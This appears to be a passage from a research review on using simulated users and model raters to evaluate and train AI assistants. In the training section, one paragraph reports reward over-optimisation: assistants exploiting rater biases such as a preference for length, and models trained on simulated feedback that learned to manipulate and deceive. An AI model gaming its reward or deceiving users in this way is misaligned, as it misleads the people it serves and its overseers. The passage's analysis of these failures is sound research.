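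Wang and colleagues also asked the simulated users to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 2. Their ratings for the practicality of the advice averaged 1.997, compared with 1.573 for people. That comparison isn't quite fair, since people talked to a wider mix of assistants and received much longer answers. A better test compares the simulated users' ratings with human annotators' ratings of the same simulated conversations. For recipes, the simulated users rated the variety of the suggestions 1.59 on average, while the annotators rated it 0.65.

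### From behaviour to preference

None of these studies directly tests whether a simulated person would prefer the same partner as a real one. Seshadri and colleagues used a single agent, so their simulators could be wrong about its success rate and still rank two agents correctly. Sheng and Paleja compared several agents, but by score rather than preference. Even a simulator that reproduced every τ-bench result would not show which agent people prefer, because in Zhou and colleagues' 451-person study, whether the agent passed was largely unrelated to what people thought of the service.

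A simulator can behave like real users without revealing what they prefer. In Wang and colleagues' data, nearly three-quarters of people gave no feedback, including both people who liked the advice and people who didn't. A simulator that copied their silence perfectly would be very lifelike, but we couldn't tell from its messages which assistant they preferred. A simulator that thanks the assistant in every message is unrealistic, yet it might still pick the same assistant as most people if asked to choose between two.

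In games, too, a simulated player can match people's actions without matching their preferences. In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, it could click on exactly the targets a person would and still not reproduce people's dislike of the Ignorant agent, a partner that kept taking those targets. Clicks show only what a player is trying to catch. The dislike appeared only when the researchers asked people to rate the agent and choose between agents.

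Simulated users need to resemble real ones because people's opinions depend on what happens during the interaction. A blunt user gets different replies than a polite one, and a confused customer discovers faults that a careful one never meets. If the simulated conversations don't contain those moments, even a good method of judging the transcripts can't show how people would feel about the assistant's response to them. For this purpose, a simulator should realistically reproduce behaviour that changes how the assistant acts, such as forgetting a detail or refusing a suggestion. Extra thank-yous may do little harm if the assistant ignores them, but they will probably mislead a rater that treats them as signs of satisfaction.

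## Language models as raters of a collaboration

When a model rater scores a single interaction, its prompt usually includes a rubric that defines each score. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a typical one. The model reads the task, the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply, then predicts the user's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the reply clearly fails the user, and a 5 means that it is complete and ready to use. Scores of 3 or below count as dissatisfied, and scores of 4 or above as satisfied.

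In *RankJudge* (2026), the rater chooses between two whole conversations. It writes an analysis, then gives the number of the worst round in the conversation it rejects, the type of mistake, and finally its verdict, "A" or "B". The conversations are synthetic and the worse one contains exactly one bad reply, so researchers can check whether a rater that chose correctly also identified the right mistake.

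A rater that chooses between conversations doesn't have to use a scale consistently, but their order can determine its choice. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), four models compared recorded conversations, and two of them picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. Overall, scoring each conversation separately and then comparing the scores worked about as well as comparing the conversations directly.

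### Taking part and reading about it

Someone who took part in an interaction knows things that the transcript doesn't contain, such as what they were hoping for. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) had people solve crosswords with help from different models. They clearly preferred TextDavinci, but it improved their answers significantly on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspect that its confident, fluent mistakes looked like help. An observer with the answer key would probably have given it a lower rating, which would have been accurate about the crossword but not about what people preferred.

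People who talk with an AI can rate its replies differently from people who only observe the same replies. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), some participants spoke to a voice assistant through software that changed how they sounded, while others only observed. For harmless replies, those who spoke to the assistant gave average ratings of 3.73 for acceptability and 3.51 for trust, compared with 3.27 and 3.06 from the observers. *Online vs Offline* (2024) likewise found that outsiders' ratings of empathetic chatbots poorly predicted the ratings of people who had chatted with them. But the outsiders also agreed little with one another, which limits how closely their ratings could match anyone else's.

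*Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, found no such difference. It compared 1,358 assessments by people who had sent the messages with 380 by replacements. After allowing for translation quality and other factors, the two groups differed by 0.009 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11. However, the senders, like the replacements, were rating recordings, and it is easier to judge from a recording whether a translation makes sense than whether a chatbot is pleasant to talk to.

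*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A language model standing in for participants can't account for those expectations unless it has information about them.

A model rater may therefore disagree with participants because it didn't take part in the interaction or because it isn't a person. Separating these causes requires ratings of the same interactions from participants, human observers and models. The largest studies of model raters each have ratings from only two of these three groups.

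### 451 customers and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues compared language models with people in the role of τ-bench customers. They recruited 451 participants, all living in the United States, through an online recruitment site. Three people did each of the 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, which produced 495 conversations, each followed by a survey. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

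One survey question was whether the agent had completed the task, with a separate answer option for requests the agent had refused because of a policy it clearly explained. Seven more questions covered efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, the smoothness of the conversation, how human-like the agent seemed, its overall performance and whether the customer would use it again.

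The User-Sim Index is the average of six components, each from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\right)$$

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$, communication style | Message length, politeness, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| $D_2$, information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
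| $D_3$, clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| $D_4$, error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| $100(1 - \mathrm{ECE})$, outcomes | How often the agent passes at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Eval, ratings | Answers to the survey | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| **Index** | | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** |

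For the four behavioural components, the researchers counted features of the customer's messages and compared the simulator's average $M$ with people's average $H$ using the Dice coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48 out of 100. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that matched people's average politeness in every conversation could score 100, even though people vary in how polite they are.

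ECE is a calibration error like the one in Seshadri and colleagues' τ-bench study, with five levels of difficulty. Eval is 100 minus the ratings' mean absolute error, expressed as a percentage of the scale.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, and communication style accounted for about 40% of the remaining difference between it and people. More capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. In Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users. The four simulators fine-tuned to resemble people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

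People's score of 97.4 for ratings looks too high. It implies an average difference of 0.026, but neighbouring answers on the rescaled questions are at least 0.25 apart. People would therefore have to give the same answer almost every time, even though each had a separate conversation. The score more likely comes from comparing averages over many tasks, in which individual differences cancel out. If the true score were 75, people's index would fall to about 89, still well above 76.

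### An easier customer

When GPT-4o played the customer in place of a person, it changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages across all tasks, compared with 8.4% for people. It also hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. In one task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested that the agent start with a different booking. In another task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and they took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

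Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with the four fine-tuned simulators. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

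They also tried to make a simulator more realistic with a prompt based on these findings. The prompt instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages dropped from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share of messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The agent's pass rates with the simulator also moved further from its pass rates with people.

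More than half of the fall came from the error-reaction component, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. This component depends on rare events. Emotional wording fell from 1.3% of messages to 0.7%, probably a difference of only a few messages in 50 conversations. The experiment shows that the prompt didn't help, but it is weak evidence that the prompt did harm.

Word matching limits the behavioural results more generally. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, so the error-reaction component doesn't really measure reactions to errors. The finding on style is more reliable, because a separate model trained to detect formality classified 70% of the default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's. The ranking of simulators also seems fairly stable. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five of them with Gemini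 3.1 Pro as the agent, only two with nearly equal scores swapped places.

The human participants were also imperfect stand-ins for real customers. They were playing a role and had no purifier to return, and 89% gave English as their main language. GPT-5 screened their conversations for criteria that included "authentic human responses", and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a check, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had labelled good. If it tended to reject the more unusual ones, real customers are even less like the simulators than these results suggest.

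### Generous about the service, strict about the task

Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at the ratings from GPT-5.1, whose agreement score with people was close to average. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did, which is 55% of the range of the three-point scale. It rated its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, which is about 21% of the range of a five-point scale. The gap for overall performance was 18%.

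GPT-5.1 rated the agent's task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. Subtracting the same number from all its ratings, to correct the ones that were too high, would therefore move this one further from people's ratings.

Some of the difference may come from the interface, which showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and database searches. Some participants complained that this made the replies long-winded, and it might make an agent feel more robotic than its messages alone would.

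Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but they were still off by 22% of the scale on average. It is an old and fairly weak model, and it imitated customers poorly in most other respects.

Other studies have found model raters too generous, though by very different amounts. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the cases that human annotators had rejected. Adding a sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised its agreement with people from a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, while experts agreed with one another at 0.72. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the model rater scored work done with GPT models only 0.33 points higher than people did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher.

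The worst case comes from *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment in which trained raters and a language model graded documents from two tasks. The model's scores averaged 13.8 on one task and 17.3 on the other, compared with 9.6 and 11.8 for the human raters. Its weighted kappa with the two human raters was −0.40 and −0.21. Higher scores alone would push kappa towards zero but not below it, so the model probably also ranked the documents differently. However, the human raters' kappa with each other was only 0.21, so the documents were hard for people to grade too.

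### When the customer and the database disagree

τ-bench's automatic reward is 1 if the agent passes and 0 if it fails. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves at most 67% that they considered successful. So a customer was no more likely to report success when the agent had passed than when it had failed. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same in both groups.

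Zhou and colleagues see this as a failure of the reward, and they are partly right, because a single number can't distinguish completing a task from correctly refusing it. The reward was 1 in 81% of the conversations in which participants reported a clearly explained refusal. Later audits also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

But the customers may be wrong too, because they can't see the database. If the agent says it has changed their flight, they can't check. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found a similar mismatch and blame the satisfaction ratings. They used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with simulated customers. Three people read 150 transcripts and rated how satisfying the service was. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. One conversation that broke off halfway through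 had a task reward of 0 but a satisfaction rating of 4.6 out of 7.

The same thing happened when people rated their own conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues reanalysed maths tutoring sessions from SimulatorArena, a collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. Of the sessions that students rated 8 or more out of 10, 38.7% ended in a wrong answer. The rate for all tutoring sessions was about 34%, based on the original study's figures, so a high rating was no sign that the student had solved the problem.

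Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which agent customers prefer needs their ratings, including the mistaken ones. A company choosing an agent also has to consider what happens later, since a customer who was happy with the chat may feel differently at the airport. Neither study followed participants long enough to measure such changes.

What a model rater measures depends on its instructions and on how much of the record it receives. Bodhwani and colleagues gave one rater the customer's goal and the full transcript, including the agent's actions in the database, and told it to grade like an operations supervisor. A second rater received only the conversation and rated it as a shopper would. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those the supervisor rater approved and 32.7% of those the shopper rater found satisfying.

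On the 150 transcripts, model ratings matched the human panel's almost as well as the panel's members matched one another. The rank correlation was 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5, against a human-human ceiling of 0.85. These results look much better than GPT-5.1's in τ-bench, possibly because the panel, like the models, had only read the transcripts, and because the models are newer. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, though, since GPT-5.1's main fault was rating too generously, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

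### SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, which makes it possible to test whether a proxy ranks assistants as people do. In 450 of the conversations, a person got help with a maths problem, and in the other 459 they wrote an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average.

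The proxy is GPT-4o, which first plays the user in a new conversation with the same assistant and then, with a different prompt, rates the assistant on the scale that people used. With a plain prompt, the simulated students and writers were wordy and polite, so Dou and colleagues added a *user profile*, which GPT-4o extracts from one real user's conversation. The profile describes attributes such as message length, grammar, how often the user asks for clarification and how they react to corrections. It can also include what a student already understands or how formal a writer wants the document to be.

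The best type of profile depended on the task. A description of how the student interacts worked best for tutoring, while document writing needed the full profile. Dou and colleagues report rank correlations with human ratings of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. These aren't correlations across conversations or across assistants. They come from 27 groups, which combine each of the nine assistants with one of three levels of difficulty or types of document. The paper's appendix gives the other two versions:

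| Rank correlation across | Tutoring, plain prompt | Tutoring, profile | Documents, plain prompt | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.36 is a weak predictor of how a particular student felt. The correlations for the 27 groups are higher, but they also reflect the proxy's ability to recognise that some problems or documents lead to worse sessions, whichever assistant is helping. The last row matters most for someone choosing an assistant. The proxy did very well there on tutoring, with or without a profile. Its correlation of 0.37 for documents could easily be due to chance, because a correlation across nine assistants has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

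Averaging explains much of this pattern. Suppose that the choice of assistant accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in ratings, and everything else (the user, the problem, luck) accounts for the rest. If we average $n$ conversations per assistant, the share of the variation in the averages that reflects real differences between assistants is

$$R = \frac{s}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and 50 conversations each, $R$ is 0.93, so the averages are reliable even though single ratings are mostly noise. With $s = 0.01$, $R$ is only 0.34. Students' average ratings of the nine tutors ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, but seven of the nine writing assistants were rated between 8.4 and 8.9, which left little difference for a proxy to detect. The other two were much weaker and the proxy scored them lower, so the ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings rather than their ranks, is 0.93 for the same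 nine writing assistants.

Averaging also helped in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where people and models rated traits such as how guarded or deferential a chatbot's replies were. Their ratings of single replies had correlations of 0.14 to 0.60, which rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot.

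The 0.77 and 0.70 may be somewhat inflated, because each profile comes from the conversation that the simulator is meant to reproduce. A profile that records a student's frustration hints at how well that tutor did, which is information a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have. Profiles taken from the same person's conversations with a different assistant would have avoided the problem.

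Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the real conversations, which shows how much simulating the user reduces accuracy. Across the 27 groups, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Simulating the user therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 for tutoring and by 0.19 for document writing, where users contribute more of the content themselves.

Dou and colleagues then used the best simulator for each task to rank 18 assistants, all with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. GPT-5 came first overall, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1. This time every assistant had the same tasks and profiles, so clues in the profiles couldn't favour any one of them. But 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in document writing, and differences that small are very weak evidence of which assistant people would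 prefer.

### The right order at the wrong level

SimulatorArena's results look much more favourable to proxies than Zhou and colleagues' do, but the studies tested different things. Zhou and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings of one agent were from people's, whereas SimulatorArena measured whether a model put several assistants in the same order as people did. SimulatorArena first rescaled each person's ratings to remove differences in generosity. Even without that step, a rank correlation would not have changed if the model had rated every assistant too high by the same amount.

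SimulatorArena's own data show both results at once. Six assistants appear both in the original human study and, in the same version, in the later ranking of 18:

| Assistant | Tutoring, people | Tutoring, simulation | Documents, people | Documents, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
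| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

In tutoring, the simulation put all six in exactly the same order as people did, but its ratings were 0.57 points higher on average. If a developer released every tutor that scored at least 8, people's ratings would approve one of the six and the simulation would approve four. In document writing, the simulation nearly reversed the order of the top five, which people had rated within 0.2 points of one another. (The simulated users didn't work on exactly the same set of problems and topics as the people, so small differences in level mean little.)

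The excess also varied between tutors. It was one point for GPT-4o mini, while Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower than it did with people. Such uneven bias can reverse the ranking of two assistants that are close in quality, and so can favouritism towards related models. Bodhwani and colleagues found that raters gave agents from their own developer an extra 0.75 points out of 7. Dou and colleagues found no such bias in their five raters. GPT-4o scored its own tutoring highest, but three of the other four raters also scored GPT-4o's tutoring highest.

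Züfle and colleagues also found that model raters detect clear differences more reliably than small ones. They used recordings of 1,636 conversations in which two strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then reported how it had gone. The study is one of the few recent tests against participants' own reports, though the conversations were not joint work with an AI system. Scores from the best of four fairly small open-weight models had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with those reports. When one of the best conversations was paired with one of the worst, that model scored the better one higher 94% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no model reached 70%, and always choosing the longer conversation was right 61% of the time.

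The same study includes 200 phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Human raters who compared the calls agreed 84% of the time on which agent had handled the task better. The best model matched their majority verdict 65% of the time, no better than always choosing the shorter call.

Small differences can also disappear because models tend to bunch their scores together. *CLARA* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing group collaboration, compared a model's scores with those of experts on a 100-point scale. The model was 8.8 points from the experts' average, while individual experts were 10.3 points from one another. This comparison favours the model, because the average of several experts is easier to match than any one expert's scores. The model's scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for how groups handled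 conflict, compared with 19.4 for the experts. A rater that stays near the middle can have a low average error and still miss the groups that are doing unusually badly.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agents and found that Claude Opus 4.8, grading as the supervisor, ranked them almost exactly as the automatic reward did, with a correlation of 0.94. But these agents ranged from very weak to very strong, and developers often have to choose between systems of similar quality. When two agents' pass rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the rater preferred the one with the lower pass rate 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for agents further apart. Such close pairs made up 55% of the pairs drawn from the better half of the agents. The 31% error rate is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 50%.

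## Training assistants against simulated users

During training, the assistant attempts the same request several times, a model rater scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are often close in quality, and model raters are worst at comparing responses of similar quality. Because training repeats the comparison thousands of times, a small but consistent mistake in the ratings can change how the assistant treats everyone who uses it.

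### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a fairly typical loop:

1. A language model reads a real WildChat conversation and summarises what the person wanted, such as converting a website into a PDF. The simulated user receives this goal, but the assistant doesn't.
2. The simulated user and the assistant talk for up to five turns each. The program runs five conversations per goal, which differ because both models' output is partly random.
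3. Two model raters, which receive the goal as well as the conversation, each score it for helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that replies from the higher-scoring conversations become more probable and replies from the others less so.

Each round covers 64 goals, or 320 conversations, and training takes about 300 rounds. People in the study's later experiment took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that pace, people could need around 10,000 hours to write the user's side of all the training conversations.

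The algorithm compares each conversation's reward $r_j$ with the average for the $g$ conversations about the same goal (here $g = 5$):

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} r_i$$

A positive $A_j$ makes the replies in conversation $j$ more likely. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

To see what happens to a rater's mistakes, write the reward as $r_j = q_j + b + e_j$. Here $q_j$ is how good a person would find the conversation, $b$ is a generosity that applies equally to all conversations, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between them. Then

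$$A_j = (q_j - \bar{q}) + (e_j - \bar{e})$$

where the bars denote group averages. The generosity $b$ has cancelled out, so leniency, a common fault in model raters, does no harm here as long as it is uniform. The varying error remains. If quality and error vary independently and to the same extent, half of the top-scoring conversation's lead is error, on average.

Repetition makes this worse. The assistant's abilities limit how far $q$ can rise, but the assistant may be able to keep increasing $e$ easily. If the rater favours long answers, for example, the assistant can write longer ones. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising after the quality it stands for has levelled off or begun to fall. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive. As precautions, they penalise the assistant for moving far from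 its original behaviour, stop when the reward levels off and use raters from two developers.

None of these precautions corrects the simulated user, which introduces a different kind of error because its replies shape the conversations used for training. If the simulated user always answers clearly, the assistant gets no practice with people who rephrase a request confusingly or skip a step. A fine-tuned simulator also has this problem, though probably to a lesser degree. As the assistant changes during training, it can steer conversations away from the simulator's training data and then earn rewards for handling replies that no person would give.

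### CollabLLM

In CollabLLM, the best-known example of this approach, Wu and colleagues wanted assistants to ask about an unclear request instead of guessing. A rater that reads only the latest reply tends to discourage this, because a finished answer looks more helpful than a question. They therefore reward a reply for where the conversation goes next:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t, m)}\big[R(t, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

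Here $m$ is the reply, $t$ the conversation so far, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The program simulates several continuations, usually two turns long, scores each resulting conversation and averages the scores. The score $R$ combines task success, brevity and a rater's judgment of qualities such as engagement.

In one example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant assumed the user also wanted everything in lower case and common words removed, and its code was wrong. The trained assistant first asked about the user's requirements. A rater that judged only the two replies preferred the code, but the questions received a much higher look-ahead reward because they led to a correct solution.

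Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They tested it in further simulated conversations, alongside the original model and a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions.

| Assistant | Documents: similarity to the target text | Code: passes the tests | Maths: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
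| CollabLLM, best-performing variant overall | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement of 18.5% is relative to the prompted version; the absolute gains are a few points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but a similar rating was part of the training reward. The tests also used the same kind of simulated user that the assistant had trained with.

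The results with people therefore matter more. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell as the conversation went on, while CollabLLM's rose.

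On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

This study shows that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that people like better. It doesn't show how much the simulated user contributed, because the untrained model used for comparison also missed the rest of the training, including the rewards for task success and brevity.

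### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues isolated the simulated user's contribution. They built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each, keeping the raters and the algorithm the same:

- The *simplest role-played* user writes every message itself, following a prompt taken from CollabLLM.
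- The *real-opening* user starts with a person's actual first message from WildChat and role-plays the rest.
- The *persona* user also starts with a real message, but has a randomly chosen manner, such as being impatient, typing carelessly or going off on tangents. All five conversations about a goal use the same persona, since otherwise an attempt could score badly just because it had drawn a difficult user.
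- The *fine-tuned* user learned from about 269,000 real conversations. It too starts with a real first message.

In the table, the raters' scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how often people preferred the assistant to the untrained one, with ties counting as half.

| Assistant trained with | Score with the simplest role-played user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Score with a second fine-tuned user | Preferred by people |
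|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | n/a |
| Simplest role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Real-opening user | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 | Not tested |
| Persona user | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with the simplest simulated user raised its score with that user by 20 points, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only about half the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The training may have helped slightly, but far less than one would expect from the score. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained with the simplest user 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%).

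These preferences come from 283 people who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Two unnamed assistants answered every message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. People often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the simplest simulated user, but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points.

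Suh and colleagues attribute the lost gain to the role-played user's unrealistic behaviour. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the same assistant still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when they tested it with the fine-tuned users. The raters that gave these scores had also been used to train it, so some of the gain may come from qualities that the raters reward but people don't care about. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since the same raters were used to train the assistant that people preferred.

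The comparison in the human study also changes two things at once, because the fine-tuned user differs from the simplest one in both its fine-tuning and its real first messages. Separating the two effects requires results from WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and model raters check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant trained with the simplest user met 53.6% of the requirements, the one trained with the real-opening user 56.6%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user 61.5%. On this measure, real first messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gain and fine-tuning for the other 4.9.

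### Why CollabLLM's result was different

CollabLLM pleased people, but the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the simplest simulated user didn't. The prompt for the role-played user can't explain the difference, because Suh and colleagues reused CollabLLM's. However, they rewarded only helpfulness, while CollabLLM's reward also included task success and brevity. The models were also different, and CollabLLM's training tasks included editing documents, which is close to what its human participants did.

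The two studies also had people judge the assistants in different ways. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant from start to finish. In the later study, participants chose between two assistants' replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. An assistant that asked a question so it could write a better draft later was therefore judged on that turn by the question alone. This format might hide the kind of benefit that CollabLLM's training aims for. Neither group tested its assistant in the other's format, so it's unclear how much this difference matters.

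### Personas and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues didn't test the effects of personas or simulator size on people. They conclude that a more realistic role-played user produces a better assistant, but on WildBench most of that improvement came from the real first messages. Adding personas raised the share of requirements met from 56.6% to 57.7%. In direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Personas made a clearer difference in conversations with the two fine-tuned users, adding 2.1 points to each score.

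A larger model helped the fine-tuned user more clearly than the role-played one:

| Simulated user | Size (billions of parameters) | WildBench requirements met by the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played with personas, Qwen2.5 | 14 | 57.7% |
| Role-played with personas, Qwen3 | 14 | 57.5% |
| Role-played with personas, Qwen3 | 32 | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 14 | 61.5% |
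| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 32 | 64.8% |

They suggest that a stronger model role-playing a user writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures people's messages more accurately. That is plausible, but their claim that size brought no significant gain for role-played users is slightly too strong. Within the Qwen3 family, the assistant trained with the larger role-playing model won 53.3% of the time, plus or minus 2.7 points, which just excludes an even split.

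Some kinds of realism also seem to matter more than others. Simulators that matched people's message lengths and ended conversations when people did tended to produce better assistants. Role-played users almost never ended a conversation. How closely a simulator matched people's capitalisation made no visible difference.

Fine-tuned user simulators may not suit every task. The ones described here were trained on open-ended chats and needed only a short summary of the goal, so Suh and colleagues expect theirs to struggle with τ-bench's long instructions. They see the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected from people on τ-bench as a first step towards training simulators for such specialised tasks.

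### Testing with an unfamiliar user

Two assistants that people could tell apart scored 88.5 and 88.7 with the simplest role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that user would see almost no difference between them. With the second fine-tuned user, which no assistant had trained with, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend testing an assistant with simulated users it wasn't trained with, as an inexpensive check before involving people.

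This check is good for comparing assistants but poor for estimating how much people will benefit, since it too showed a 12-point gain for the assistant that people didn't prefer to the untrained one. It may also favour the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned user, because both fine-tuned users learned from WildChat, though from different conversations. But that assistant also scored highest with all three role-played users, so the shared data source can't explain the whole result.

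In conversations with the fine-tuned user, both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the one trained with the real-opening user declined faster than the one trained with the fine-tuned user, so the gap between them grew. The gap hardly changed in conversations with the real-opening user. An assistant trained only with cooperative users may cope with an unexpected second message but do worse with each one that follows.

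### Why writing showed the largest gaps

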